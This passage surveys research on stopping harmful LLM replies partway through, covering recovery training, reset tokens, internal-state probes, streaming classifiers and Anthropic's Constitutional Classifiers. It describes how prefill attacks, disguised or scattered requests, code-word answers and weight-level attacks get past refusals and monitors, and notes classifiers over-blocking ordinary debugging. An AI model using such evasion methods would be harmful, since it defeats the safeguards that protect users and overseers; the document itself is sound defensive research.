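Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, began by counting where in a reply refusals occur. They put 800 requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using six kinds of attack. Words of refusal appeared within the first five tokens of 478 replies and later in only 2, so the model almost never refused if it hadn't done so at the start.

Their method, decoupled refusal training, adds a second lesson to one much like Qi and colleagues':

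loss = − log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σ log p("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first term again teaches a full refusal after a harmful opening, with k anywhere up to the length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to output "sorry" at every token position in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore trains the switch to refusal at 200 positions, whereas the first term trains it at one. Many of these positions are mid-sentence, so the training directly counters the tendency to finish a sentence before refusing, which Claude 3.5 Haiku showed in its bomb reply.

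The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 examples of ordinary helpfulness. The attacks' average success rate against Llama-3-70B fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. One attack, which makes the request look like text for the model to complete instead of a message from a user, succeeded 4.0% of the time after the new training, compared with 25.0% after training with Qi and colleagues' method. The extra practice at switching seems a likely reason, though the comparison comes from the researchers who proposed the new method.

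The model was still weakest against disguised requests. Requests hidden in code succeeded 21.5% of the time, and those that another model had rewritten to seem innocent succeeded 24.0% of the time. As in Chua and colleagues' tests with code, the model may not have recognized the harm well enough to act on it.

It is also unclear how far this training teaches a model to judge its own reply. Every harmful answer in the data follows a harmful request, so the model could do well by learning to stop at any point if the request is harmful. A useful test would pair a harmless request with a reply that turns harmful. The model would probably stop only if it were judging the reply rather than relying on the request.

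Llama-3-70B's average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed, going from 81.9 to 81.4. The version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions lost slightly more, falling from 91.6 to 89.0 in mathematics and from 97.8 to 94.3 in general helpfulness. These tests contain few harmless requests that a model is likely to stop answering by mistake. The attack success rates also don't show how much of an answer a model wrote before it said "sorry".

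### Openings compared with later phrases

Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns to recover from a harmful opening also recovers from harmful text elsewhere in a reply. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training: on ordinary refusals, on refusals that follow a 50-token harmful opening, and on refusals with harmful phrases inserted in the middle.

For the third kind, they tried 32 random positions in each refusal and trained on the worst. They found the worst position by calculating

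margin = average log p(next harmful tokens) − average log p(refusal opening)

where the refusal opening is whichever of four stock phrases the model considers most likely. A large margin means that the model strongly favours carrying on with the harmful answer. Training then makes the refusal more likely from that position. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which a model practises on the inputs it currently handles worst.

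The table gives attack success rates. Each range runs from the shortest harmful text in the tests, 25 tokens, to the longest, 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Refusals after later harmful phrases | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

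Training on openings only partly protected later positions, whereas training on later phrases protected the opening almost as well as training on openings did. The results were less favourable for Gemma-2-9b-it, which was more vulnerable at the start after training on later phrases (13.8% to 29.2%) than after training on openings (7.1% to 22.6%).

After training on 50-token openings, the rate was 9.0% for openings of that length and 20.9% for 100-token openings. Qi and colleagues varied the length in their own training, so this version of their method may be somewhat weaker than the original.

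The third kind of training used later positions and also picked the hardest of 32 examples, so some of its advantage could come from the harder practice. Training on phrases at a single random position, without picking the hardest, would separate the two effects.

These success rates can also miss substantial harm, because a model could write a sentence or two of harmful detail before a stock refusal phrase and still pass. Lyu and colleagues included harmless requests in the training to preserve usefulness, but reported no results for usefulness or false stops. The method also worked against an attack that was not used in training, cutting GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%.

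### Taking back what the model has written

A speaker can correct a wrong word but can't unsay it, and so far the same has been true of these models. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) let models retract text by adding a reset token to their vocabulary. When a model writes this token, the software deletes the reply up to that point, and the model starts again. The deleted text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

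Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers used a safety classifier to select an opening section of each harmful answer that was already recognisably unsafe, then trained the model to follow it with the reset token and a safe reply. This had almost no effect. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B used the token in only 0.2% of its replies to harmful requests.

The second stage used preference training on two kinds of pair, where ≻ means "is better than":

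harmful start + reset + safe reply ≻ harmful reply

safe reply ≻ safe start + reset + harmful reply

After this stage, the model reset in 49.9% of its replies to harmful requests. Its rate of unsafe replies was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without.

The models evidently reset much more often than they needed to, since the comparison models had given unsafe replies to only about 5% and 11% of the same requests. The second kind of pair may be partly responsible. It is meant to discourage needless resets, but the worse reply in it also ends harmfully, so a model can learn to avoid the harmful ending and still reset needlessly. The researchers mention the option of a pair in which both replies are safe, which would have isolated the needless reset, but they did not try it.

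The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks, so these false stops mostly affect harmful requests. On those requests, the user waits about a second longer for the first word that stays in the reply, and the system produces about 12% less usable text. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. General helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

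How much harm a user sees depends on the software as well as the model. If the software waits until the reply is finished before showing it, the user sees none of the deleted text. If it shows each word immediately, the user may read the harmful part before it disappears, and anyone running the model on their own computer can keep the deleted text. The model may still reset before it writes anything harmful, as in one published example where it reset right after writing "Sure,".

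Resets cut the success rate of prefills from 85.0% against the comparison Llama model to 2.6%. They also worked fairly well against an attack that the researchers designed to stop the model from resetting, reducing its success rate from 73.0% to 21.0%.

AutoDAN was harder to resist, and still succeeded 37.0% of the time against Llama even though the model reset in 84.5% of its replies. So in at least 21.5% of cases, the model reset and then gave a harmful answer anyway, because the prompt that had led to the first harmful answer was still there for the second attempt. A provider could avoid this by replacing everything after a reset with a fixed refusal, but then every mistaken reset would become a false refusal.

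Deleting the whole reply is also wasteful if only one sentence is a problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) gives the example of a toxic phrase after pages of acceptable text. Its method can go back to any earlier point and replace only the problem passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this with two special tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for how far to go back. Both methods let a developer choose how readily the model backtracks for each kind of violation, so a false stop could remove only a phrase.

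*Course-Correction* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead left the harmful text in place and used synthetic preference data to teach models to turn back sooner. The data ranked replies that correct themselves above those that never do, and early corrections above late ones. Most of the other methods in this section treat a refusal after 5 harmful tokens and one after 50 as equally good, although the reply may already have given away something useful by the 50th token.

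### Learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Most of these methods used harmful text that the model in training had not written. A model that learns to turn back from another source's harmful answer may not detect the start of its own. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having reasoning models practise recovering from unsafe reasoning they had written themselves.

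While the model works through a set of requests, a separate guard model checks its reasoning token by token. If the guard marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software stores the reasoning up to and including the first of them. Later, the model has to continue from the stored text. The store holds 256 examples and drops the oldest first, so the model practises mainly on its recent errors.

The model makes 16 attempts from each starting point. For a harmful request, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. For a harmless request, the answer must also not be a refusal. The training then compares each attempt with the others:

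advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts recover, each of those has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure has one of about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to do what the successful attempts did. If all 16 fail, there is no success to compare them with, so the model learns nothing from them. Young's theory predicts the same difficulty for a model that never recovers.

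These models sometimes recovered even before the training. Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three at this size, recovered from the first 50 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, a set of 16 attempts would include at least one success about 71% of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true figure is probably lower, but the model would still have plenty of successful attempts to learn from.

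The table shows how often each model gave a safe answer after its own unsafe reasoning, before and after the training.

| Model | First 50 tokens, before | First 50 tokens, after | All the unsafe reasoning, before | All the unsafe reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7% | 74.8% | 8.4% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 82.1% | 13.0% | 63.4% |
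| Qwen3-8B | 7.5% | 87.7% | 2.8% | 81.1% |

The researchers' description of recovery as stable at different depths fits Qwen3-8B, but the first model's recovery rate fell by almost half when it had to continue from all of its unsafe reasoning.

The training used only direct requests, so jailbreaks tested the models on cases they had not been trained on. On one set of jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers rose from 56.0% to 95.1%. The same kind of reinforcement learning without the stored reasoning reached 82.8%. A method that used fixed unsafe reasoning from another source reached 80.2%, so for this model it was no better than training without errors. The advantage of using the model's own reasoning was much smaller for the Llama-based model, which reached 94.6% with its own reasoning and 93.0% with the fixed reasoning. The researchers had to rebuild the competing method because its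 code was not public, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

False stops did not increase much. Two of the models answered a larger share of harmless requests that sound alarming, while Qwen3-8B's share fell from 98.8% to 96.4%. Math scores stayed about the same.

In one published example, the prompt was a request, disguised as a puzzle, for a way to mislead a breath-alcohol test. The trained model called the request "a bit concerning", then reasoned that the user might be a student and began to consider how it could be done. Yong and Bach found this kind of excuse behind self-jailbreaking. But the model then questioned the phrasing, considered how somebody might misuse an answer, and declined.

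However, the training does not remove the unsafe reasoning. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model is rewarded no more for turning back early than for turning back just before it answers. That is acceptable if users can't see the reasoning. If they can, the model may still show them harmful material before refusing, a problem Struppek and colleagues found in several reasoning models.

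The method's most serious weakness is harm that is hard to detect. The researchers tested it on attacks in which the reasoning moves gradually towards a harmful request, so that no single step looks alarming. Before training, the two DeepSeek models never answered these safely. After training, they did so 23.5% and 37% of the time, far more often than with any competing method, but they still failed in most cases.

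The guard model may be part of the reason. Judged against GPT-4o on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of its warnings were correct, but it missed 904 unsafe pieces, about a third of the total. Since the model is trained to recover only from reasoning that the guard has flagged, it gets the least practice on the errors that are hardest to recognise.

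## Can a separate check stop a reply that the model would continue?

Recovery training changes the model, and it works less well on disguised requests. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and use a separate check to stop the reply. Norman thought people must have a similar monitor, separate from the process that selects their actions. For a language model, the check can read either the model's internal state or the text of the reply.

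### Starting the turn again

Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang, Estornell and colleagues proposed in October 2025, uses the model's internal judgement of harm. The researchers first measured how quickly models stop refusing after a harmful opening. Because strong models rarely write long harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave the beginnings of these answers to other models as prefills and searched the next 50 tokens each model wrote for stock refusal phrases.

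On one set of requests, a 25-token prefill, roughly one sentence, cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers considered more deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

The remedy uses a short marker, normally hidden from users, that chat software puts before each of the model's turns to show that the model should reply. Inserting this marker into the middle of a harmful answer often made models stop and refuse.

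Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety training, in which refusals come right after the marker. Inserting the marker gives the model a new opening, the part of a reply that safety training protects best. The second opening also has the advantage that the harmful text before it makes the purpose of the request clearer.

To test whether the model's state at the marker shows whether a reply is harmful, the researchers collected about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful replies. Every 25 tokens, up to 500, they recorded the state at the last word so far and at a marker inserted after it. They then trained probes to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. In all the model families they tested, probes at the marker were more than 99.5% accurate on replies held back from training. Probes at the last word did substantially worse.

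The difference grew with the length of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the request. As the reply continued, they separated at the marker but became more mixed at the last word. The token that names the assistant's role often gave the clearest signal, and other parts of the marker also worked much better than an inserted line break.

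All the harmful replies came from the fine-tuned GPT model, which also wrote the test prefills. The harmless ones came from other collections, so the probes could have learned something about that model's style. Style probably isn't the whole explanation, because the last word of each reply came from the same text but gave a much weaker signal. Tests in which the guarded model writes its own harmful text are still better evidence.

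### Two defences built on the marker

The researchers used the marker to build two defences. In the first, which they call rethinking, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original reply.

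In the second defence, the software inserts the marker in the same way, but a linear classifier, called a probe, reads the model's state there and determines whether to stop the reply. The model doesn't have to write a refusal, so this can work even when its state indicates harm but it would continue the reply.

The table compares these checks on Gemma-2-9b-it. The middle column gives the range across four sets of harmful requests, each with a 500-token harmful opening. The last column covers harmless requests that sound harmful.

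| Check | Harmful replies stopped | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Rethinking at the marker | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe at the marker | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate model from Meta | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate model from IBM | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |

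In the last column, the 14.0% counts Gemma's own refusals of harmless requests, while the figures for the checks count only their warnings. A probe can stop a reply but can't undo a refusal, so Gemma would still refuse at least 14% of these requests with the probe running.

False stops could add up because the software checks each reply many times. If a probe were wrong on 0.5% of checks and its errors were independent, it would stop a harmless 1,000-token reply, which is checked 40 times, about 18% of the time. In practice, on seven standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the probe stopped at most 1.8% of Gemma's replies on any one test.

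Rethinking is limited by how reliably the model itself refuses. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500-token prefills, but was less effective on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe still stopped nearly all of the DeepSeek model's harmful replies, so the model's internal state evidently indicated that the replies were harmful even when its text did not.

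The probe also worked when the guarded model wrote the harmful text itself. Checking every 25 tokens, it cut the success rate of four standard jailbreak methods against Gemma from over 50% to 2%. This makes it less likely that the probe had only learned the fine-tuned GPT model's style. However, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if any check gave a warning, so the 2% doesn't measure how much harmful text the model wrote before the warning. The four methods also target the model's refusal, and an attacker who knew about the probe might target the probe instead.

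The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, whereas a separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token reply. Checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% more computation, because each check takes roughly as much work as generating one token. Rethinking can add up to 20% if the model generates 20 extra tokens for every 100.

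The probe requires access to the model's internal state, as does the steering of attention heads that Deng and colleagues tried. Rethinking works without that access, so it can also protect some models available only through a company's interface.

### Classifiers that read unfinished text

Other checks read only the text. Developers have trained most of them on complete replies, so a service must either show the reply as the model writes it and withdraw it later if it fails the check, or make the user wait until the check has finished.

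Running the same classifier on unfinished text doesn't solve the problem, because it wrongly flags many more harmless replies. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete replies. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it checked them whole, but 37% when it checked them again after each new token. Each check is another chance for a mistake, and the classifier wasn't trained on unfinished replies.

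The researchers therefore built a streaming content monitor, which learns from labels on individual words. They used a language model to mark the harmful sentences in about 29,000 replies, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. These labels are crude, since many of the words would be harmless in other contexts, but the method is practical for a large collection.

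Training combines the word labels with a label for the whole reply:

loss = α L_token + (1 − α) L_reply + β L_agreement

L_agreement = − log(1 − c + c·m)

The first two terms penalise wrong judgements of single tokens and of the whole reply. The third, the agreement loss, compares c, the monitor's estimated probability that the whole reply is harmful, with m, the highest probability it gives to any one token. If c is 0.9, this loss is about 1.27 when m is 0.2 and 0.09 when m is 0.9. The monitor therefore learns that a harmful reply should contain at least one harmful token. After training, the researchers remove the part that judges whole replies and keep the part that scores each token as it arrives.

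The service can choose how many tokens, k, the monitor must flag before the reply is stopped. As the researchers raised k towards 10, the share of warnings that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for services aimed at children and a higher one for customer service.

With k chosen on separate data, the 7-billion-parameter monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. Removing the agreement term lowered the rate of wrongful stops to 0.7% but raised the rate of misses to 7.6%.

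On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after 18% of its tokens. It caught about half within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The harmful replies in the collection average a little over 400 words, so 18% is about 75 words. Stopping there prevents most long sets of instructions, but not a dangerous detail in the first sentence.

The word "However" was one useful cue. In one example, a reply explained why poaching is illegal and damaging, then used "However" to introduce a guide to poaching. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's bomb reply, "However" introduced the refusal. So a monitor can't treat the word itself as a sign of harm, but it may be useful to check more closely where a reply changes direction.

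Li and colleagues tested the monitor on held-out replies from the same collection as its training data, and they acknowledge that it may miss kinds of harm that those data don't cover. Their main experiments also didn't include attempts to deceive the monitor.

### When people try to fool the monitor

Anthropic has tested its monitors against people trying to get past them. Its first Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's request with one classifier and the model's reply with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text and have the model put it together. They could also have the model answer in code words or metaphors that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request.

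These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this type and to 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic used a classifier that checks the reply together with the request and updates its assessment as new text arrives. It then looked for versions that needed less computation. The table shows the results when paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A serious failure is an attack that, according to a grading model, got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

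| Safeguard | Serious failures | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last three systems had only eight serious failures between them, too few to show which is safest. The fall in cost is much clearer. Experts outside the testing programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

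In the final system, a probe reads Claude's internal state throughout the reply and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. The system uses their combined score to determine whether to stop the reply. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the rate of false stops would be somewhat lower.

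Anthropic had to deal with incomplete text too. Suppose two replies share a harmless first sentence, but only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm on the shared sentence, although nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic instead weights the loss at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all scored positions s in the reply. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore call the beginning harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident warning in a harmless reply costs it a great deal. This suits a system in which one warning ends the reply.

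In tests on recorded jailbreaks, Anthropic's probe let through almost as few attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It used the ordinary words of the reply, where Zhang and colleagues had found only a weak signal. But it also used every layer of the model, averaged over several tokens, and covered a narrower range of harms. A probe may be able to detect harm without the special marker if it combines signals from enough layers and tokens. Testing both probes on the same model would show how much the marker improves detection.

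The way a probe averages its scores also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a basic version that averages over the whole text:

score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

Here x_j is the model's internal state at token j, w is the probe's learned weight vector, and n is the number of tokens. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.88, which hides the harmful passage. An average over recent tokens would still show it.

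### What developers use now

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to stop a reply as it streams since Claude 4, and they are always on. The software reports these stops separately from refusals the model writes itself. If an application sends the stopped exchange back unchanged, the refusals continue, so developers have to remove or reword the turn that caused the stop.

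Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six recent models with safety classifiers, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 has a biology classifier and a cybersecurity classifier, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. When a reply is stopped partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial reply, though a streaming application may already have shown it to the user.

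Developers can also have another Claude model take over after a stop. The second model starts afresh if the application waits for complete replies, but if the application streams them, Anthropic passes the partial text to the second model to continue. The second model is then continuing words it didn't write, much like a model given a prefill. The risk depends on how harmful the partial text is and on the second model's safeguards, but starting afresh seems safer.

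Anthropic accepts more false stops where it considers the danger greater. For Claude Fable 5, it widened what it calls the safety margin, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, the classifiers sometimes block ordinary work such as debugging.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also use checks in stages, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026). Google's probe checks for misuse of Gemini in cyberattacks and refers about 8% of traffic to a larger model. The combination does better than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. For biological risks, OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models had a fast classifier to detect the topic, then a reasoning model to decide whether the user could see the reply.

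Manohararajah and Thangarasa design chips for running such checks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the drawbacks of existing ones. Still, the compromises they describe are real. A service that checks a reply in large chunks must either delay the text or show some of it unchecked. A check that runs in the background may finish after the user has read the reply. They also note that, by Google DeepMind's own account, its probe methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to them.

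Limits on prefills, such as those on Anthropic's newer models, remove one way to get a harmful reply before any check is needed. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *migration guide* suggests alternatives to prefills, such as structured outputs, which enforce a format directly. Users can still try to persuade the model to write a harmful opening itself.

### Models that anyone can run

A safeguard built into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would go wherever the model goes. The best-known attempt to build an interruption into them is circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their training disrupts the internal states that produce harmful text, using a loss of roughly this form:

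loss = a · max(0, cos(h′, h)) on harmful text + b · ‖h′ − h‖ on harmless text

Here h is the original model's internal state, h′ is the state of the model in training, and a and b set the balance between the two terms. On harmful text, the loss falls to zero once the new state is no longer similar to the old one by this measure. On harmless text, the new state has to stay close to the original. When the method works, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to lapse into nonsense. This interruption doesn't require a refusal or depend on how the reply began.

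Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of a range of attacks on Llama-3-8B by about 90%. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler later broke the protection every time by directly altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This requires access to the weights, which anyone can get for a downloadable model. In another 2024 study, people who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that included circuit breakers.

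In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences, again including circuit breakers. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Circuit breakers stop some attacks, but they are much less effective against a determined attacker than the early results suggested.

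Whoever runs the model decides whether to use the other safeguards. Struppek and colleagues note that closed models typically rely on external defences, whereas models with downloadable weights have to rely mainly on internal ones. A company that hosts such a model can add a guard like Llama Guard, read the model's internal state with a probe and refuse prefills, but someone running it on their own computer can leave out all three.

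Any-Depth Alignment has the same limitation, because someone who fine-tunes a model to be harmful is unlikely to run its probe. The probe still stopped about 90% of Gemma's harmful replies after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, so the model's ability to distinguish harmful text had largely survived.

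## What do error taxonomies suggest for designing a refusal that interrupts itself?

Recovery training and separate checks both stop some kinds of failed refusal much better than others, so a developer needs to know which kind to prevent. Safety engineers also choose remedies for human error by the type of error. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that training can't eliminate slips, because well-trained people make them during familiar tasks. Better design can make slips less likely. HSE considers training the key to preventing mistakes. It also warns that some errors fit no single category and may need several remedies.

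### Matching the remedy to the failure

A model that recognises harm but keeps complying needs a way to act on that recognition during the reply. A model that has reasoned its way to an innocent interpretation needs better judgement, and one that misread the request needs to reassess it once the subject is clear.

| Failure | Nearest human error | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised, reply continues | Slip | A check during the reply | Strong for prefills |
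| Reasoning supplies an excuse | Mistake | Better judgement of requests | Strong in small models, from 50 training examples |
| Harm becomes plain after the reply begins | Misreading | A second look | Good at fixed intervals; untested when timed to the subject |
| Disguise hides the harm throughout | Mistake | Training on disguises, or a guard that reads request and reply together | Partial |
| Requests escalate gradually | Plan continuation | Judging the latest request afresh | Untested |
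| Harmless request sounds harmful | Capture by refusal | A second look at the refusal | Untested as an interruption |

The main evidence for checking for harm again during a reply comes from Any-Depth Alignment, in which Zhang and colleagues found that an inserted marker revealed harm more clearly later in a reply than just after the request. They checked at regular intervals, but a check could instead run as soon as the reply names its subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's bomb reply, that would have been before the first specific detail.

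HSE's advice about slips doesn't fully apply to models, because training does help with the model failures that most resemble slips. Qi and colleagues used training alone to make a model much better at recovering from harmful openings. The human equivalent would be for the fish-shop driver to rehearse, hundreds of times, turning back after missing the turning. Hardly anyone does this, but a developer can give a model that kind of practice fairly cheaply.

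Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) also suggests that asking for confirmation helps people catch slips but not mistakes. Someone who means to type a capital W but presses the shortcut for closing a window is surprised by the confirmation prompt and cancels. Someone who means to close a window but has selected the wrong one expects the prompt and agrees without reading it.

Asking a model whether its own reply is harmful is a kind of confirmation. It worked well on Gemma's prefilled replies, the more slip-like case, but should work less well after a model has written itself an excuse, if the excuse is still in its context. Yong and Bach's models judged nearly all requests correctly when asked separately. A better check for this failure might therefore give the model the request and the answer without the reasoning between them, like asking a colleague to look at the problem afresh.

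### Forcing functions

People can ignore a confirmation. Norman describes a stronger remedy, the forcing function, which prevents the next step if an earlier one has failed. Many cash machines won't pay out until the customer has removed the card, because people often forget the card but seldom forget the money.

An interlock makes steps happen in the right order. For example, a microwave oven cuts the power when someone opens the door. The equivalent for a model is software that shows each piece of text only after it passes a check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested such software in *SentGuard*.

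A dead man's switch is also an interlock, one that lets a machine run only while the operator holds down a spring-loaded switch. Some operators tied the switch down or put a weight on it, so designers tried versions that require repeated presses or answers to queries. This suggests that a model's reply should stop if a verdict is missing, and that the model should not be able to supply the verdict itself. Both rules are sensible, but they are untested as ways to make refusals more reliable.

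A lock-in keeps an operation going, as when a program won't close until the user has decided whether to save. Applied to a model, it would prevent a reply that has turned to refusal from turning back. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a similar guard, whose verdict stands for the rest of the reply once it has flagged something. The paper doesn't test this feature separately. A lock-in should help with refusals that start properly and fail later, but it would also make a mistaken refusal permanent.

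A lockout keeps people away from danger. In many American public buildings, a gate on the ground-floor stairs stops people fleeing a fire from running on into the basement. Anthropic's newer models already have a lockout, because they reject prefills. A narrower, untested version would let a model discuss a dangerous subject in general terms but hold back the first specific detail until it had passed a stricter check.

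People often disable forcing functions that get in their way. Norman thinks the stairway gate works because people notice it but don't find it annoying enough to prop open. False alarms cause a similar problem by eroding operators' trust in their warning systems, according to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A developer whose check stops many harmless replies will be under pressure to loosen it or turn it off.

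### What checklists and pauses achieve

A checklist adds a check at a fixed point but usually leaves people free to carry on. Airlines in the United States must use checklists on all commercial flights, and two pilots normally go through them together. Norman considers their value in aviation proven.

The evidence from medicine is more mixed. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant change across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%. Both studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes could have affected the results.

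A randomised trial of a childbirth checklist in India, published in 2017, avoided that problem. Birth attendants who received the checklist and coaching followed many more of the recommended practices, but the combined rate of deaths and severe maternal complications was almost the same with the checklist (15.1%) as without it (15.3%). More checks don't guarantee less harm, so a developer should measure the harm that still occurs as well as how often a check runs.

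A fixed check can also fail if whoever is carrying out the task decides whether to stop. Flight crews usually continue an unstable approach despite the rule requiring a go-around, and a DeepSeek model often kept complying when Any-Depth Alignment gave it a chance to refuse. A probe that could stop the reply on its own was much more reliable.

Pauses can cause slips in people, as they did for the people making coffee in Botvinick and Bylsma's study. But software can check a temporary copy of a model's reply without disturbing the original.

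### Where to place the checks

Suppose that each check wrongly stops a harmless reply with probability f, and that the errors are independent. After n checks,

P(false stop) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 1,000-token reply might have 40 sentences. If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless reply, checking after every sentence stops 3.9% of harmless replies, while checking after every token stops 63%. To match the sentence-level figure, each token-level check would need a false-stop rate of about 0.004%, 25 times lower.

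Checking less often lets more harm through. In this example a sentence has 25 tokens, so if harm begins at a random point in a sentence, the user sees about 13 tokens of it before the next check. This assumes that the software shows text immediately. If each check also misses the harm with probability m, the average number of harmful tokens that escape is

13 + 25m / (1 − m)

About 16 tokens get through at a 10% miss rate, and about 38 at 50%. Sixteen tokens from a long set of instructions may be of little use, but they could also contain the one detail somebody was missing. Frequent checks therefore make more sense for subjects where a short answer can be dangerous.

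The ends of sentences are also natural choice points, since models seem to change course more easily there and a complete sentence gives a guard more to evaluate. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that guards reading unfinished text block too many sensitive but harmless replies and are weaker against jailbreaks, because they lack the text that follows.

The software should also run a check after a set number of tokens, because punctuation alone is not a reliable trigger. Yu and colleagues split replies at commas as well as at the ends of sentences, which gave chunks of about ten tokens. But a reply with no punctuation, like one Haiku wrote in a test by Lindsey and colleagues, would never trigger a check that depends on punctuation.

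### When the checks fail together

The checks are probably not independent, because neighbouring checks read almost the same text. If all the checks on a reply were right or wrong together, they would wrongly stop only 0.1% of harmless replies, no matter how many checks were run. But repeating the check would then be useless, because later checks would miss whatever the first one missed.

Yu and colleagues found that checking a reply repeatedly can cause many false alarms. They tested two guards designed for complete replies, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen and WildGuard-7B. On complete replies from the researchers' own test set, both scored about 95 out of 100 on F1, which counts both missed harm and false alarms. When the same guards checked the replies after every chunk, each wrongly stopped about 45% of the safe ones. If the 16 checks on an average reply were independent, each check would have to be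 wrong nearly 4% of the time to produce that rate.

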